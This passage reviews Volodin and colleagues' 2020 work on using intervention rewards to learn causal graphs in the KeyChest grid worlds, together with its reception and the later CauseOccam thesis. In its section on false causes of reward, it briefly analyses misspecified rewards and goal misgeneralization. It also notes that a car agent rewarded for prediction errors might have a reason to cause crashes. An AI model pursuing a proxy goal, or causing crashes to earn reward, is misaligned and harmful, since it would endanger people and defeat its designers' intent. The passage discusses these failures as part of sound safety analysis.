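Their explanation is that an agent using Edge or Node learns the true graph quickly, but only after it has picked the right target. The number of possible arrows grows with the square of the number of features, from 25 for five features to 400 for twenty. Loss rewards the agent for any error it finds, so the agent doesn't need to guess the target. The Edge calculation above suggests another reason, since even a test of the false arrow may not produce the data needed to correct it.

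The comparison leaves out exploration rewards that ignore the graph, such as a bonus for visiting rare states. An agent with that bonus might also use up its key and eat without one, so the experiments don't establish how much of the improvement comes from using the graph's errors. Volodin and colleagues also tested only one family of small grid worlds. They knew the true cause of health and included both it and the false cause in their hand-written features, so the regression only had to distinguish between them.

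Two statements in the paper make the results harder to interpret. In the main text, Volodin and colleagues blame the baselines' failure partly on a random policy that "often collects the food before the keys". Taken literally, this means the agent often eats without having a key, which is exactly the data the regression needs to drop the false link. Elsewhere they say the agent usually gets the key first, so they probably reversed the order here by mistake.

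The other, more serious statement is in an appendix, where they write that they learned the graph on evaluation data without noise. The false link depends on noise. Without noise, the regression would prefer the food signal if the agent ate even a few times without holding a key. On map B, the baselines might still fail if the agent always had a key when it ate, because the food signal and the conjunction would then be identical in the data. On map C, where the items move around, a random agent should sometimes reach the food first. If the regression used noise-free data there, noise cannot explain why the runs without interventions never found the correct graph.

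## Robust generalization, mistaken goals and the paper's reception

The KeyChest experiments tested whether a learned graph was correct. In the December 2020 version, Volodin and colleagues state that they judge success by the causal model, not by the agent's final performance. They also suggest in the introduction that causal reasoning could "arguably" cure several weaknesses of reinforcement learning, including poor performance under distribution shift (when an agent meets situations that differ from those it was trained in), but they don't test this.

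### From a correct graph to better behaviour

Volodin and colleagues propose a way to use the graph to guide an agent's behaviour, but leave it to future work. A program would search the graph for chains of features that end in a high reward, then reward an agent for bringing about those features in the right order. In KeyChest, the chain would be to pick up a key, keep it and reach a chest. They write that such a controller might handle distribution shift better, because the agent would rely on the correct features.

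A small example shows why that is plausible. Suppose an agent has ten steps of health left, with food three steps to its left and a key eight steps to its right. A controller with the correct graph sends the agent to the food. If the graph contains the false arrow from keys to health, the controller sends the agent to the key first. The food is then eleven steps away, and the agent starves on the way back. On map C, where the key lies close to the food, the same mistake would add only a short detour.

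A correct graph still holds on a new map, because food raises health wherever it is, but the graph wouldn't protect the agent against every change. If the designers changed the rules so that food was poisonous, the agent would need new data. If they repainted the keys, the hand-written program that computes the features might no longer count them, and the graph would receive the wrong inputs.

Robustness can also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example with a noisy cause and a clean correlate, the false model predicts better than the correct one as long as the agent encounters only data like that produced by the random policy.

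Smaller prediction errors also don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose two actions bring rewards of 0.50 and 0.55. An agent using a model that predicts 0.56 and 0.54 would choose the worse action, even though both predictions are nearly right. With a model that predicts 0.20 and 0.40, the agent would choose the better action, even though the total squared error is 30 times as large. The minimax graph limits the worst prediction error. To protect the agent's performance, one would instead limit the worst regret, the difference between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got.

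*A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers several methods by other researchers that connect learned graphs to behaviour more directly. Zhu and colleagues proved bounds on how well causal and ordinary world models generalize, and built an algorithm, FOCUS, that learns a causal structure from recorded data and uses it to train a policy. Nair and colleagues had an agent intervene in a scene while a network inferred the causal structure from images. A second network then used this structure to reach goals, and the method generalized better to new causal relations.

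Peng and colleagues' system, CDHRL, came closest to the proposed controller. It alternates between looking for causes among a game's variables and building a hierarchy of subgoals from the variables the agent can control. They tested it on a two-dimensional version of Minecraft and on a simplified survival game called Eden. These methods make it more believable that a causal graph can help an agent act, but they differ from the KeyChest method in too many ways to show how much removing one false arrow would help an agent.

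### Causal confusion in trained agents

There is more direct evidence that false causes harm behaviour. The best-known cases come from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings that show a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking usually lasts for a while, the light predicts the driver's next action very well. A program that learns to brake when the light is on may never start braking. Without access to the light, it would have had to rely on the view of the road, so the extra information makes its driving worse. Researchers call this failure causal confusion. Volodin and colleagues cite earlier work that used interventions to counter it.

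Lyle and colleagues found that agents that learn by trial and error can also pick up false causes, even though such an agent finds out what happens when it fails to brake. These false causes can lead to catastrophic failure under even mild distribution shift. Because this finding is about how agents behave, it supports the motivation for the 2020 paper better than the paper's own experiments do, but it does not show that an intervention reward would prevent the failure.

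Larger and more varied datasets may not prevent it either. Suppose a model learns how reliable a food signal is from two worlds that look alike. The signal is right 90% of the time in one world and 30% in the other. With equal data from both, the best single prediction is 60%, which is wrong in each world. More data in the same proportions would not change that prediction, even though half of it came from the world where the agent will be used, unless the model had some way to tell the worlds apart.

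Large language models could have the same problem, because they first learn from a fixed body of text. When they later act as agents, their actions can create situations the text never covered, where a correlation that held in the text may fail.

One reply to this argument is that a large network can often work out a hidden variable from context. In the example above, three correct signals in a row raise the probability of being in the first world from 50% to 96%. This helps only if the context contains such clues, and an agent may also mistake the effects of its own actions for clues. Another reply is that text describes many experiments, and that people learn most of what they know about causes by reading. That seems right about knowledge, but a model that can state a causal fact may still rely on a correlate when it acts.

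A third reply is that developers can go on training a model through interaction. This is the most promising of the three, since interaction can produce data that no fixed dataset contains. But interaction is not always enough, because how much it helps depends on what the agent tries. In KeyChest, the agents interacted with their environment for tens of thousands of episodes, and those trained on the environment's reward still did not produce the right data on map C.

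### False causes of reward

In the paper's graphs, reward is a feature like any other, so the regression can give it a false cause. This happens in the example with the noisy cause f₁ and the clean correlate f₂, where random exploration puts almost all the weight on f₂. If the agent later finds a new state that turns on f₂ but not f₁ and gives no reward, the model predicts a reward of 0.99 there. It predicts only 0.01 in state B, where the actual reward is 1. An agent that plans with this model will therefore choose the new state over state B.

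It is easy to confuse this mistake with two other ways in which an agent can end up doing the wrong thing.

A correct causal graph would not help with a misspecified reward, where the designers reward something other than what they want. If they want the agent to open chests but reward it for picking up keys, the agent will gather keys. The graph would accurately show that picking up keys brings reward, and the agent might even use it to gather them faster.

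The other is goal misgeneralization, where the reward is right but the agent learns to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal in training. Suppose the agent gets its reward for opening chests, and the training maps always have more chests than keys, so collecting every key is a good habit. On a map with many keys and a single chest, the agent may skilfully go on collecting keys it can't use.

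Interventions might help with this second problem if the agent used the graph to choose its actions. Its mistake would then appear as an arrow from keys held to reward. To test it, the Edge method would train the agent to maximize the number of keys held minus reward, so the agent would hold keys without opening chests and produce the data needed to refute the arrow.

The agents in the paper don't use the graph to choose their actions. PPO adjusts their policies directly, so a policy may favor collecting keys, and correcting the graph would not change that. The experiments therefore test neither a misspecified reward nor goal misgeneralization. A suitable test would train agents on maps with more chests than keys, have some plan with the original graph and others with the corrected one, and count how many chests each group opens on maps with more keys than chests.

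The first version of the paper mentioned AI safety as a motive, and the second dropped the phrase. The work is relevant to AI safety, but indirectly. An intervention reward also brings a risk outside a grid world. In a car, a model trained on ordinary driving would probably predict crashes badly, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors might have a reason to cause crashes.

### Publication and response

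The work began as an internship project. In *ms-thesis*, the online repository for the later thesis, Volodin dates the internship at Google Research to autumn 2019 and lists it among the first parts of the thesis project, along with a semester project at the Swiss university EPFL in spring 2020.

The paper appeared online in February 2020. On 26 April, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon presented it at an online workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. According to the programme, ICLR's *Causal Learning for Decision Making (CLDM)* (2020), the organisers chose two other papers for talks and placed this one in two of the three poster sessions, with a recorded presentation and a chatroom.

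The subject suited the workshop. In announcing ICLR's *Workshop on Causal Learning For Decision Making*, the organisers note that performing every possible intervention may require too many resources or be impossible, so researchers need to know which ones reveal the most. They add that reinforcement learning agents seem to explore less intelligently than people, who form hypotheses and design experiments to test them. The programme also included Lansdell's escape room and the work by Nair and colleagues.

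The paper appears to have received little published response. Tom Bewley summarised the first version in *Weekly Readings #19* in February 2020. He called the idea of trying to disprove the current model "elegant and compelling", and liked that the best of the three rewards was also the simplest. But every intervention requires training an agent with reinforcement learning, and Bewley expected this to take a lot of computation in large environments.

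A run on map C takes 50,000 episodes, which is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot whose episodes lasted one minute each would need about 35 days of continuous operation. An agent could save some of that time by reusing what it learned in one intervention, such as how to walk to a chest, in the next.

In the December version, Volodin and colleagues respond to some of the feedback. They thank David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who also had a paper at the workshop, for suggesting a better objective for the causal learner. They also compare their work with *Learning Causal Models Online*, which Javed, White and Bengio released in 2020 after the first version appeared. That paper also starts from models that rely on spurious correlations because their data are incomplete, but it approaches a causal model indirectly instead of searching for the true one. Volodin and colleagues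 list three advantages of their own work: they learn the graphs of practical reinforcement learning environments, define the minimax graph and compare several kinds of intervention.

### Learning the features from pixels

The most substantial continuation of the 2020 paper is CauseOccam, the master's thesis Volodin completed at EPFL in July 2021. One weakness of the paper was its hand-written features. CauseOccam instead learns features from raw observations, assuming that good features are those that need the fewest arrows in the graph.

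The system has three main parts. A neural network called the decoder turns each observation into a short list of features. A model predicts the next values of these features, and a switch for each possible arrow controls whether the model can use that arrow. A third network, the reconstructor, has to recover the observation or the reward from the features. Without the reconstructor, the decoder could output the same numbers for every image, and the model would predict them perfectly. Volodin compares this to closing one's eyes and correctly predicting that everything will be dark.

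In the version that needs the least prior knowledge of the problem, training minimizes the number of arrows while keeping the errors in predicting features, predicting observations and reconstructing observations below fixed limits. Each arrow's switch is on with some probability. The program draws the switches at random many times, compares the average loss when a given arrow is on with the average loss when it is off, and raises or lowers that arrow's probability accordingly. While an error exceeds its limit, the program keeps increasing its weight, which tends to turn arrows on. Once the errors are small enough, the weights fall and the program starts removing arrows.

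Volodin proves that this search, which learns a sparse graph and its features together, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In practice, training sometimes stopped at a poor solution. Even in a simple environment with five variables and linear rules, the program sometimes returned a graph with more arrows than necessary. Proposition 1 of the 2020 paper assumes a learner that always finds the best graph, so its guarantee does not apply here.

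In the VectorIncrement environment, an image with its pixels scrambled in a fixed way shows five counters, and each of five actions adds one to a different counter. After about 7.5 hours, CauseOccam found a graph with fewer arrows than Volodin had expected. Four of its features matched four of the actions, and another tracked the number of steps taken. The remaining counter needed no feature, because its value is the number of steps minus the other four counters. The step feature alone was enough to predict when the episode would end.

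Volodin considers this graph correct, and it is correct for prediction, but it is more doubtful as a causal graph. The image contains no clock, so the decoder has to infer the number of steps from the counters, whose total rises by one at every step, whatever the action. If the environment ends an episode after a fixed number of steps, the step count is the real cause and the counters' total is only correlated with it. No policy could reveal the difference, so someone would have to edit a counter from outside.

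CauseOccam succeeded only on simplified versions of KeyChest. When the observations contained only the agent's position on a 5×5 board, it recovered the two coordinates and the actions that change them in about three minutes. With the health bar added, it also found the health variable, in about six hours. Neither version showed the agent any food or keys, so the false link between keys and health could not arise.

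Preferring fewer arrows would not have removed that link, because an arrow to health from "food and keys > 0" and an arrow to health from the food signal each count as one. If the conjunction predicts health better in the collected data, a sparse model will include it too.

Volodin expects sparse models to cope better with distribution shift. For instance, if an obstacle changed shape, one might retrain only the decoder. The experiments in the thesis and those from 2020 examine the graphs but do not test this expectation.

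The thesis also leaves combining learned features with interventions to future work, although Volodin suggests that it would make exploration more structured and learning faster. The 2020 method computes its reward from the features, which never changed in KeyChest. In a combined system, if the decoder kept changing while the agent was training, a reward for holding no keys could become a reward for something else. The program would probably have to freeze the decoder during each intervention and then refit it together with the graph.
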